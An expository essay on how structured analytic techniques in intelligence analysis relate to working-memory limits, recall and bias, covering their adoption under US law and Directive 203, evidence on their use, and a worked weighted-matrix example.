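# Structured analytic techniques as aids to memory in intelligence analysis

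## The memory limits that analysts work under

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that make an intelligence analyst's reasoning visible, so that the analyst and others can examine and revise it. Agencies teach them for questions such as why a state has moved two brigades to its border with a neighbor.

The troops may be training, putting pressure on the neighbor during a negotiation, preparing to invade, or responding to a threat the state believes it faces. The evidence might consist of satellite pictures of fuel trucks, an intercepted order canceling leave, a ministry statement about training, a human source who predicts war, unusual rail traffic, and the fact that units went to the same place two autumns ago. Each item can fit one explanation well and another badly, so six items and four explanations require twenty-four judgments. The analyst also has to remember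 how far to trust each source and what the state did in earlier crises. When a seventh report comes in, the analyst should, in principle, reconsider every explanation.

In *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, Spellman (2011) describes intelligence analysis as making sense of "a complicated mass of information" to explain the present, reconstruct the past that led to it and predict what comes next. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of structured techniques, lists "the inherent limitations of the human mind" among the perennial problems of the work, along with the complexity of events and gaps in the information.

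Memory accounts for a good part of those limitations. One example comes from the US agencies' review of their own performance before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, quoted in Heuer's (1999) *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. By their own accounts, analysts had often worked from "the day's take", compared it hastily with the previous day's material, and written their reports without systematically reviewing the evidence as a whole. The reviewers blamed the routine of daily reporting rather than memory itself, but that routine leaves analysts to rely on memory for anything older than the previous day's material.

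A technique might ease this load, widen the range of things the analyst considers, or make the final judgment more accurate. These effects are separate, and a technique could well ease the load without changing accuracy.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. Long-term memory is the store of knowledge and experience, and it has no practical limit on its capacity. A person must retrieve an item from long-term memory before using it, a process called recall. In *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, Finley (2025) states that information in the short-term store lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it, and calls the limited capacity of working memory "the major bottleneck of human cognition".

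The best-known estimate of this limit is seven items, plus or minus two, which the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. Miller noted that people could repeat back about seven items straight after hearing them, and could sort simple stimuli such as tones into six or seven categories before they began to confuse them. According to Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he only cautiously raised the question of whether this match was more than a coincidence. The number still entered the literature for analysts. Heuer relies on it, as does Sinclair (2010) in *Thinking and Writing*, a 1984 CIA monograph that the agency reissued with a new introduction.

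*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. A chunk is a meaningful group that the mind handles as one item. Much of the gap arises because some experiments let people use strategies that raise their scores, such as silently repeating a telephone number and breaking it into groups. When Chen and Cowan suppressed silent repetition in experiments summarized in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recalled about three chunks however long the list was.

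A common visual test shows how researchers arrive at such a figure. A person sees N colored squares for a moment, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to judge whether one marked square has changed color. Suppose the person has kept k of the squares in mind. If the marked square is one of those, the answer will be right; otherwise the person guesses. Let H be the share of real changes that the person detects, and C the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls unchanged. Whatever the person's habits of guessing, H and C then add up to 1 + k/N, so that

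k = N(H + C − 1).

If a person sees eight squares and answers correctly on 75 percent of both kinds of trial, k is 4. Young adults often score between three and four on this test, though Morra and colleagues also list studies with averages above five.

Psychologists have not settled whether the limit is four or seven. Juan Pascual-Leone, whose own tests give results of six or seven, objected that Cowan counts the things a person holds in mind but not the operations the person performs on them, which also take up attention. When Morra and colleagues gave people both kinds of test, the averages differed by about one unit. They explain the difference by proposing that people doing the colored-squares test use one unit to carry out the task itself. If that is right, comparing two reports takes up some of an analyst's capacity in addition to what remembering them requires.

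How much people can hold in memory also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects results that range from around eight digits and close to six concrete words down to four or five colors and one or two shaded cubes. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a dispute between theorists who believe memory has a fixed number of slots and those who believe it has a shared resource that gives each item less precision as the number of items grows. The dispute matters little for an analyst with twenty-four judgments to make, because all of the estimates are far below that number.

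How overload affects the contents of memory is perhaps more important than the exact number of items it can hold. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on a word picked at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list, and very rarely with a word they had not seen. They still remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. Word lists are very different from intelligence reports, but an analyst could make a similar mistake by remembering both the claim about canceled leave and the unreliable source, and wrongly connecting the two.

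Relating items is also a different task from holding them in memory. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In intelligence work, for example, canceled leave may point to an attack if no exercise is scheduled but mean little if one is. Whether the army has called up its reserves would add another variable. The researchers chose these problems because a person has to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split the task into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that people can relate at most about four variables at once.

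The University of Queensland (2005) reported that confidence fell along with performance. It warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on "a simplified version of the task", leave some aspects out and decide wrongly, especially under time pressure. The warning goes beyond what a test with graphs can establish, but it fits an analyst on a deadline who settles the border question by looking at the troops and forgetting the negotiation. The limit applies in full only to problems that cannot be divided into parts. The case for writing analytic problems down in pieces starts from the fact that many of them can be divided, at least partly.

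### Chunking and expertise

Most people can hold only about seven unrelated digits in mind at once, such as 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. The twelve-digit sequence 911 007 101 123 is easier, because a reader who knows the emergency number and the fictional spy has four things to remember instead of twelve. This grouping is called chunking, and it relies on long-term memory to give each group meaning. People can still hold only about the same number of chunks, but each chunk contains more information.

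Expertise works in much the same way. Heuer describes an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a board with 20 to 25 pieces for five to ten seconds. When the pieces were placed at random, masters and ordinary players both remembered the positions of about six. When the position came from a real game, ordinary players still remembered about six, but masters could usually reproduce nearly all of it. The masters did better because they knew many patterns and could take in a whole group of pieces as one, not because they had larger working memories.

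Heuer presumes that the same holds for analysts. He cites similar research on doctors but no direct test on analysts. Someone who has followed an army for ten years may remember fuel trucks, rail traffic and a tent camp as one item, "the autumn exercise", and have room left for the intercepted order. A newcomer has already used most of the available space on the trucks and trains. Experienced analysts lose this advantage outside their field, as the masters did with the random boards.

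Relying on familiar patterns also carries a risk for analysts that chess players do not face. Heuer points out that the rules of chess stay the same while foreign governments change, so a pattern that was accurate some years ago may no longer be. An expert who has taken this year's deployment for the usual autumn exercise may be slower than a newcomer to notice that it is something else.

### Why knowledge fails to come to mind

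An analyst with plenty of room in working memory can still fail to recall a fact he or she knows, because nothing cues it. Suppose the analyst read years ago that an army moved blood supplies forward before its last real offensive. Current reports on that army don't mention medical units, so nothing reminds the analyst of this fact. When a colleague says the word "blood" over lunch, the analyst remembers it at once.

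Heuer uses a deliberately simple picture of long-term memory because the scientific theories remain speculative and incomplete. He compares it to a huge, multidimensional spider web in which each thought connects to others, and a person retrieves an item by following the threads to it. The more threads lead to an item, and the more often a person has followed them, the easier it is to recall. Some groups of connections are so closely linked that they come to mind as a unit, which psychologists call a schema; the chess masters' patterns are examples. Thinking one's way back into an old subject helps because it activates related memories, and names and events that seemed lost begin to return. The same mechanism produces mental ruts. Each time the analyst thinks about the border as a matter of exercises, only the threads to exercises get stronger.

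Ease of recall is a poor guide to importance. People easily recall events that were vivid, recent or affected their own welfare, and they tend to judge a kind of event more probable when they can recall more instances of it. Spellman asks whether more members of the United Nations have English names beginning with P, I or N. Most people answer by thinking of countries, and Iraq, Iran, India and Israel come to mind quickly because they are in the news. But at the time of writing, eight members had names beginning with I, compared with nine each for N and P.

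Analysts may also struggle to recall evidence they once set aside. According to Heuer, people seldom reorganize old memories in light of new information. A report that seemed irrelevant in March does not become easier to remember in June, even if the analyst's views have changed so much that the same report would look highly significant if it arrived then. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's manual, recommends that analysts record their checks on each source and report as they go. This modest remedy reduces both the pull of recent reports and the forgetting of earlier doubts. Mnemonic methods instead give a new fact a cue when the person first learns it.

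### Capacity, recall and bias

Writers on analysis often fail to distinguish limited capacity and failed recall from bias, which is a systematic tendency to err in the same direction. Someone who is merely overloaded might err in any direction, but Spellman stresses that the well-known errors of reasoning are not random. Confirmation bias, for example, is the tendency to seek or interpret information in ways that favor what one already believes.

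Expectations can bias what people see even when they have very little to hold in mind and nothing obscure to recall. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman that Heuer describes, people saw playing cards flashed briefly on a screen, some of them doctored so that the spades were red and the hearts black. They were slower and less accurate with the doctored cards than with normal ones. Knowing that such cards existed improved their performance, but not to the level they reached with normal cards.

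The three problems contribute to one another. If analysts recall recent events most easily, their judgments will lean toward those events, and a failure of recall has produced a bias. Even so, a remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

Writing things down compensates for limited capacity. An analyst who draws up a table of the four explanations and the six pieces of evidence can see all twenty-four judgments at once. But the table contains only what the analyst thought to put in it, so the blood supplies will be missing if they never came to mind.

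A searchable archive helps analysts recall earlier cases, but it can also give them more to keep in mind. An analyst who searches for earlier deployments on the same border may get back forty reports, and then has to weigh the forgotten case along with thirty-nine others.

Impartiality does not increase working memory capacity either. The participants who interpreted graphs in Halford and colleagues' study presumably had no stake in the answers, but they could not interpret five-way interactions.

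A remedy for overload may not also reduce bias. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce report a controlled experiment that the Mitre Corporation, a US research organization, ran in 2004. It tested analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The technique reduced confirmation bias among participants with no professional background in intelligence, but did not measurably reduce it among professionals, who used the same matrix. This was a single experiment on people working alone, so it cannot settle the question.

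The US government's own classification of the techniques cuts across these distinctions. It groups them by what they are supposed to do for an argument, and a technique from any of the three families might act on capacity, on recall, on bias or on none of them. As Artner and colleagues summarize the families:

- Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and lines of argument easier to inspect.
- Contrarian techniques challenge the current view.
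- Imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and alternative scenarios.

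## How the techniques became official practice, and how much they are used

In the late 1970s, Heuer argued for writing problems down, in good part because people can hold so little in mind. When the same ideas later appeared in official standards, their stated purpose was to reduce bias and to show readers how analysts had reached their conclusions.

### From scholarship to psychology

Sherman Kent, a history professor who joined American intelligence during the Second World War, wanted analysts to work like scholars. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who later taught the subject, writes in the introduction to Heuer's book that Kent thought the scientific study of the past could serve as a model for judging current events and estimating future ones. Kent pictured a good analysis as a pyramid, with a broad base of facts, sides of sound assumptions, and the most likely outcome at the top. The pyramid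 describes a finished argument and doesn't help analysts keep track of the facts at its base.

In the preface to his book, Heuer explains that he read psychological research on how people make judgments from incomplete and ambiguous information, picked out the experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts, and rewrote the technical reports in language analysts could understand. He expected some psychologists to find the result oversimplified. In his articles, he did not test whether the laboratory findings held for analysts at work.

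Davis writes that Heuer aimed to help analysts compensate for the mind's limitations when a problem has ambiguous information, many players and changing circumstances. The small capacity of working memory was one of Heuer's main reasons for putting a problem on paper. Sinclair's 1984 monograph also drew on cognitive science.

From early on, Heuer was also concerned with a problem other than memory, which was that analysts gave too little attention to alternative explanations. This concern grew out of the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer who defected to the United States. A series of suspicious events seemed to show that Nosenko was a plant, and Heuer concluded that American intelligence had made too little effort to explain them in any other way.

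### Davis and alternative analysis

Davis gave fixed expectations much more weight. From 1983 to 1992 he ran a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures, in which analysts presented informal case studies. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Davis (1992) called the main problem "mind-set", meaning everything an analyst knows about a subject, distilled into a framework for making judgments.

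The agencies' own reviewers had blamed the routine of daily reporting for the failure to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Davis attributes the failure to misjudgment rather than overload, in an essay that Bruce (2016) introduces in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. The analysts knew that Egypt and Syria had mobilized their forces, but took this for an exercise or a defensive move. They believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had rebuilt its air force, which would take several years. A decade later, their supervisor recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and then for Z, and by then the war had begun.

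A running record would have helped the analysts if they had lost track of earlier reports. If they saw each report and explained it away, a fuller record might have changed little unless someone had also worked out a rival explanation. A written list of warning signs might have helped in either case by reminding the supervisor that they had agreed to act at X.

Davis's main remedy was alternative analysis, working systematically through explanations or outcomes other than the accepted one. He doubted that warnings about bias were enough, because he thought cognitive biases, like optical illusions, persist even after people are told about them. He did not want to abolish mind-sets, though, because they let experts write assessments on time and usually serve them well while events continue on course. Bruce quotes him as saying he needed "some 20 years" to appreciate structured analysis fully.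 He came to value it as insurance against judgments that rest only on private reasoning, unstructured debate among colleagues and the opinion of a boss.

Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, promoted a related method called linchpin analysis. The analyst identifies the "drivers", or key variables, and then states the "linchpins", the argument's essential assumptions about those variables. In the border case, the negotiation might be a driver, and the belief that the state will not attack while talks continue might be a linchpin. According to the part of Davis's introduction reproduced in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, MacEachin chose these blunt words because many CIA professionals disliked academic ones.

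### The 2004 Act and Directive 203

These arguments were still confined to specialists when the CIA published Heuer's articles as a book in 1999. They became public policy as a result of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Three sections of the US *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* deal with the quality of analysis. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". The Act gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for this. Section 1019 requires regular, detailed reviews of finished intelligence. Reviewers must check, among other things, whether analysts described their sources properly, expressed uncertainty, separated evidence from assumptions,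 and included alternative analyses where appropriate. Section 1020 provides for an official analysts can go to with concerns about poor method, bias or political pressure.

Later writers often describe the Act as stricter than it is. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, says the Act "mandates that analysts use these techniques". But the three sections name no structured technique, and an agency could meet the requirement for alternative analysis by asking a second team to argue the other side. The sections also don't mention memory or overload.

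The detailed standards came in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* records the first version, dated June 21, 2007. The version now in force is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its five broad standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine further standards of tradecraft, the profession's word for its working methods.

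The directive comes closest to prescribing structured techniques under the heading of objectivity, where it requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but it does not say which ones. At least one later account quotes the 2007 version as telling analysts to use structured techniques routinely, but the current text has no such sentence. *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) reports that experts at a February 2020 meeting described the directive as setting out the characteristics analysis should have rather than how to do it.

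Several of the nine standards nevertheless reflect the earlier arguments. Analysts should state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument, and explain what follows if it proves wrong. They should assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and list indicators that would make one alternative more likely. They must express probabilities in terms chosen from fixed sets, in which "likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent. Kent had seen the need for such a scale in 1951, when he asked colleagues what an official estimate had meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

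One standard could help with memory, although ODNI does not present it that way. Analysts must say whether a major judgment agrees with what the agency has already published, so they have to look up the earlier judgment instead of relying on memory. But the standard covers only conclusions, so an analyst can meet it without rereading the old evidence.

### How the stated purpose changed

Neither the Act nor the current directive prescribes particular techniques, so they spread mainly through manuals and courses. The CIA's school for analysts, named after Kent, produced *A Tradecraft Primer* in 2005, and the government issued a public edition in 2009. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion volume of 2008 added sixteen methods, from timelines and link charts to weighted rankings, with almost no overlap with the *Primer*. Artner and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation, a US research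 organization, report that Marine Corps intelligence developed 28 structured models, approaches and techniques for the battlefield. In 2011 Heuer and Randolph Pherson, a retired analyst, published a handbook of several dozen techniques, which they enlarged in later editions.

The Defense Intelligence Agency presents its techniques as a first line of defense against common cognitive biases. Its advice on recording earlier doubts is a rare reference to memory. The foreword also recommends the techniques as a way to meet ODNI's new requirements, including its evaluations of finished products. The introduction promises that the more techniques analysts use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments, but it does not claim that they will be right more often, and greater confidence without greater accuracy would do harm.

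Externalization, the practice of putting the parts of a problem on paper or a screen, also gained a new purpose. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a summary of Heuer and Pherson's handbook, defines structured analysis as a way to externalize thought so that other people can share it, build on it and criticize it. It links this change to the need to move information quickly between organizations and to combine expertise that is now widely scattered. In this account, analysts write a problem down as much for their colleagues as to relieve their own working memory.

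The failures of 2001 and 2003 probably explain much of the shift. Critics of the Iraq assessment complained about assumptions that nobody had questioned, whereas overload is a difficulty that an analyst faces in private. A written procedure also gives an agency something to show Congress. Although officials stopped mentioning the older purpose, it is still valid, because the same table can relieve an analyst's memory and give a reviewer something to inspect.

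Britain, Canada and other allies adopted versions of the approach. The 2020 conference compared how members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, put the American standards into practice. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* reports that within the United States, national agencies and the military's combatant commands accepted the standards but the wider Army did not, and that many people in the Army think they are relevant only to high-level strategy.

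### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The directive appears not to have changed in this period. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still had the 2015 version in the summer of 2026. Earlier amendments had strengthened the role of the ombudsman for analysis and required annual training in the standards.

Congress changed the training in December 2025. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires it to be a stand-alone course that teaches analysts how to report bias, politicization or a lack of objectivity. The law also introduced an annual survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence community. Five organizations, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must also survey the people who produce their intelligence at least once a year for two years. The questions cover whether staff perceive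 bias or politicization, which kinds of product they think are most vulnerable to it, and whether they have reported their concerns.

"Bias" has a broader meaning in the new provisions than it had for Heuer. Davis separated cognitive biases, which come from the ordinary workings of the mind, from distortions driven by ideology or political preference. The provisions group the two together and emphasize politicization. A matrix may help an analyst notice neglected evidence, but it offers little protection against a superior who wants a particular answer.

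The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (August 5, 2026) recommends a bill that would write Directive 203 into law for all-source intelligence, meaning analysis that combines several kinds of reporting. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, however, warns that tradecraft could become a "performative" bureaucratic exercise. It calls for standards that cover the use of AI, including records of the data and prompts behind a result, and suggests that AI tools could do some of the work of testing rival hypotheses.

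### The case for using untested techniques

Heuer and Pherson defend the techniques on the grounds that they have face validity, meaning that they look suited to their purpose. In a passage that Artner and colleagues quote, they argue that a technique has face validity if it is designed specifically to reduce or avoid a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. Artner and colleagues add that agencies have invested a great deal of time, money and staff in the techniques, which suggests that the agencies' experience with them has generally been good.

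This argument supports claims about memory better than claims about accuracy. A written table will obviously still hold its judgments next week, but looking at it doesn't show whether they are correct or whether the analyst would have reached the same conclusion without it. Heavy investment doesn't settle these questions either, because an agency under criticism has reasons to pay for visible training even if it doesn't improve forecasts.

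Some psychologists who study judgment argue that agencies adopted the techniques before they had been adequately tested. In their view, gifted insiders who knew the psychological literature but had no training in research methods developed the techniques, and agencies adopted them because they seemed sensible. Allied services, they say, followed to avoid falling behind what the most powerful organization called best practice. The critics argue that plausibility is not enough, because most ideas that seem good fail when tested.

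They also object that the official approach assumes bias runs in only one direction. A course that warns everyone against overconfidence will make an underconfident analyst worse. Researchers who checked more than 2,000 Canadian strategic forecasts against events found that the analysts had been underconfident.

According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer acknowledged in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test the techniques systematically. But in 2010, when members of an online forum for intelligence teachers suggested testing analysis of competing hypotheses, he asked why a "common sense judgment" in its favor was not enough. He said he would be inclined to ignore an experiment that did not reproduce exactly how agencies use the method.

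His concern about realism was reasonable. Artner and colleagues similarly criticize the few existing experiments, most of which tested people working alone, although agencies often use the techniques in groups. But almost no experiment could meet a standard of exact reproduction, and Heuer himself asks analysts in his book to accept laboratory findings about people who were not analysts. The agencies could also have run more realistic tests themselves. When the RAND team interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014, it found no agency that routinely measured how often its staff used the techniques or what effect they had.

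### How many analysts use them

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency and then interviewed 15 of them. Even after the 2004 Act, about one in three of those surveyed said they never used structured techniques. A survey this small, from a single agency, cannot give a rate for the whole intelligence community.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* also reports which factors were associated with using the techniques. Training in analysis had the strongest association, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.41. Seeing the techniques as valuable had a weaker association, at 0.23, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Training may lead people to use the techniques, but analysts who already like them may also seek out more training. Similarly, people may come to value a method because they have used it.

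Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and analysts' use of the techniques (p = 0.74). This is surprising, because lack of time is the standard complaint. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts consider the techniques too slow, especially for current intelligence with short deadlines. Advocates reply that work done early in a project saves time later, when editors and other offices have to agree on the text. The Defense Intelligence Agency says that defining the question properly takes only five to ten minutes with practice, but that beginners tend to think it takes too long.

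The survey does not prove the complaint wrong. It had only 80 respondents, so it could have missed a modest effect, and if nearly everyone at the agency was short of time, comparing analysts would show little about the effect of time pressure. The survey does suggest that looser deadlines alone might not persuade the non-users. Analysts who doubt that a matrix will improve their answer have no reason to fill one in, even when they have time.

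Some critics also say that the techniques leave no room for expert intuition, cannot keep up with changing conditions, or cannot take in all the variables of a complex problem. Many practitioners see value in the techniques but doubt that any procedure can substitute for expertise and intuition. Artner and colleagues agree that the results depend on the user's skill and knowledge, and that the techniques are unlikely to help if analysts treat them as boxes to check.

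### What RAND found in finished papers

For their pilot study, Artner and colleagues examined three samples of papers that agencies had published. The first consisted of longer CIA papers, called intelligence assessments, from two weeks in July 2014. The second consisted of papers, excluding short memos, from the National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis on behalf of the whole intelligence community. The third was a random selection of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues from 2013.

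| Sample | Papers | Papers showing a technique | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments | 29 | 6 | Three sets of scenarios, one check of assumptions, one exercise with two opposing teams, one set of indicators |
| National Intelligence Council products | 14 | 4 | One scenario exercise, one "what if" exercise, one box on scenarios, one appendix of indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers | 20 | 8 | Five sets of scenarios, one brainstorming session, one matrix of indicators, one set of historical analogies |

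Of the 63 papers, 18 (29 percent) showed the use of a structured technique. The researchers chose the CIA because it was said to particularly emphasize these techniques, and chose long papers because analysts were more likely to have had time to use them. The rate in short daily reports is probably lower.

Scenarios account for more than half of the 18, and none of the papers displayed an analysis of competing hypotheses. Some analysts may have drawn up a matrix and left it out of the final text. Artner and colleagues consider this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts had done their research. Still, a table kept as a reminder of the evidence is the kind of thing analysts might leave out. The pilot measured how visible the techniques were in finished papers, so it does not show how often analysts used one privately to aid memory.

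The reviewers thought well of many papers that used no technique. They mainly criticized these papers for tending to present a single outcome in which current trends continued, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind it. Papers that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. They were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at setting out their logic.

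One CIA assessment listed the four assumptions behind a widely accepted judgment. For each assumption, the analysts set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in the information, what would follow if it were wrong, and any sign that it had once been true but no longer was. It would be very hard to keep all of this in mind, and the written version lets a later analyst recheck each assumption. Another assessment revisited scenarios from a 2013 paper to see how they might now develop. The reviewers thought scenario papers would have only limited value without this kind of follow-up.

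The structured papers also had faults. Most of the scenario papers in the third sample did not explain how the analysts had developed their scenarios, so readers could not tell whether the scenarios came from a structured method or an expert's hunch. Some lists of indicators were so general that it would have been hard to tell whether an indicator had appeared.

The techniques may not have caused the broader range of outcomes. Analysts who already wanted to discuss several futures may have chosen scenarios for that reason. The subjects also differed. All the structured papers dealt mainly with uncertain future developments, while some of the others addressed factual questions with definite answers. The result also follows partly from the method, since an analyst who writes three scenarios necessarily describes three outcomes. The reviewers who judged quality could see which papers used a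 technique.

The pilot did not examine accuracy. To judge accuracy, reviewers would need to know what the right answer had been at the time of writing, and a simple accuracy score would reward analysts who took on easy questions. A paper that lists four possible outcomes may also prepare readers for a surprise and still rank the wrong one as most likely.

Artner and colleagues called for larger reviews, surveys of analysts and readers, and controlled experiments comparing groups that use a technique with groups that do not. Artner said in a 2022 interview that the intelligence community had not funded a continuation.

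## Breaking a problem into parts and writing it down

In most structured techniques, the analyst divides a problem into parts that a person can judge one at a time (decomposition) and writes those parts down (externalization). Psychologists have studied both, mostly with tasks very different from intelligence work, such as remembering letters or guessing how many car accidents happen in a year.

### Heuer's argument

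In one chapter of his book, Heuer argues for both breaking a problem into parts and writing it down. He asks readers to multiply 46 by 78 in their heads. One way is to multiply 40 by 78 to get 3,120, multiply 6 by 78 to get 468, and add the results to get 3,588. No single step is hard, but most people lose track of one number while they work on another. The same steps are easy on paper because the person doesn't have to remember 3,120 while working out 468.

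Analytic problems outgrow working memory quickly because their parts are related. Among n variables, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2,

since each variable can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying by n counts every pair twice. Four variables make 6 pairs, five make 10, six make 15 and eight make 28.

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Working memory holds only a few items.
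2. The relations among the parts of a problem multiply faster than the parts do.
3. Writing the parts down frees capacity that a person would otherwise spend on remembering them.
4. The freed capacity leads to better judgments.

Heuer points out that Benjamin Franklin described the idea in a 1772 letter to the scientist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important decision. Franklin said he knew too little to recommend a choice but could recommend a method. He wrote that hard cases are difficult mainly because the reasons on both sides are "not present to the mind at the same time". Different reasons come to mind at different times, so the person keeps changing sides.

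Franklin's remedy was to draw a line down half a sheet of paper and head the two columns Pro and Con. Over three or four days he jotted down each reason as it occurred to him. Then he estimated the weight of each and struck out those that balanced, such as one reason in favor and two lesser reasons against that together weighed as much. Once he saw which side was ahead, he waited another day or two in case anything important came up, and then decided.

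This method helps with recall as well as capacity, because during the days of waiting new cues can bring up reasons that Franklin did not think of at first. Heuer similarly thinks that lists prompt people to add to them, although a list can also look complete when it is not. Franklin believed that he judged better this way and was less likely to make "a rash step", but his only evidence was his own impression.

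The premise about working memory is secure, since even the higher estimates of its capacity are far below 28.

The formula for pairs is also correct, but it is only a rough guide to how hard a problem is. It counts many pairs that have no bearing on the answer, and it leaves out larger combinations, such as the 56 groups of three that eight variables make. In the border case, six items of evidence and four explanations make ten elements and 45 pairs. A table that sets the evidence against the explanations covers only 24 of these pairs, omitting the 15 pairs of evidence items and the 6 pairs of explanations.

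The table is manageable largely because it leaves these pairs out, but some of them may be important. For example, the human source who predicts war may be relying only on news of the order canceling leave. If so, the analyst has counted the same news twice, and the table will not show the error.

### A weighted matrix

Franklin's columns suit a choice for or against a single course of action. For a choice among several options, Heuer recommends a matrix and gives the example of deciding which of three cars to buy. The buyer lists the qualities that matter, such as price and styling, and divides 100 percent among them by importance. For each quality, the buyer divides 10 points among the cars. The buyer then multiplies each score by the quality's percentage and adds up the results for each car. This method is called multiattribute utility analysis.

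An analyst could use the same method to work out what the government in the border case would prefer to do. Suppose the government can bring the two brigades home, keep them at the border to pressure the neighbor during the negotiation, or invade. The analyst believes its leaders care about four things. The figures below are only illustrative.

| What the leaders want | Weight (percent) | Withdraw | Keep up pressure | Invade |
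|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions from the neighbor | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Few military losses | 30 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Low cost | 20 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Support at home | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 320 | 370 | 310 |

The total for keeping up the pressure is (40 × 4) + (30 × 4) + (20 × 3) + (10 × 3) = 370, which makes it the leaders' best option.

The analyst then does a sensitivity analysis, checking whether a plausible change in the figures would change the result. Suppose a colleague thinks concessions deserve a weight of 60 rather than 40. The weights still have to add up to 100, so the colleague takes the 20 points from military losses. Keeping up the pressure still scores 370, but withdrawing falls to 240 and invading rises to 390. Invading started 60 behind keeping up the pressure and gains 4 for each point of weight moved, so the two options tie when the colleague has moved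 15 points.

The matrix keeps four weights and twelve scores in view, and lets two analysts who disagree find the figure they disagree about. But its result depends on those figures, and few analysts could defend a score to within a point. With the original weights, moving one point for concessions from "keep up pressure" to "invade" puts invading ahead, by 350 to 330.

Weights are also harder for the analyst to set than for the car buyer, who knows their own preferences better than anyone, because the analyst has to guess what other people want. If those guesses are wrong, the calculation will still produce an exact but wrong total.

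### What people gain by writing things down

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as writing a shopping list or setting a reminder. Their experiments mostly support the claim that writing things down reduces the load on memory.

Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, had 114 people listen to lists of two to ten letters, at about one letter a second, and repeat them in order. They had to rely on memory in one set of 30 trials, and in another they could write down whatever they liked with pen and paper. Being able to write improved their accuracy, especially on the longer lists. People with weaker memories did not write more often or benefit more than others, which fits Heuer's view that strong analysts need these tools as much as weak ones do.

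Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, used lists of the same lengths and also found that writing helped most with the long ones. People who had practiced on difficult lists later wrote more, particularly for short lists, and many of them kept writing out of habit. Such a habit can be wasteful, since people tend to offload more than they need to, according to *Get the unbalance right*.

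*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) combines the results of many such experiments. Offloading helped more when it was required than when it was optional, and it narrowed the differences between individuals. These findings give some support to agencies that require analysts to keep written records, although a rule about recording information is much less demanding than a rule about how to reason with it.

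Reminders to do something later also work well. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which such reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, though using them took some time and effort. An analyst who writes "reconsider the exercise explanation if the army calls up its reserves" is setting the same kind of reminder.

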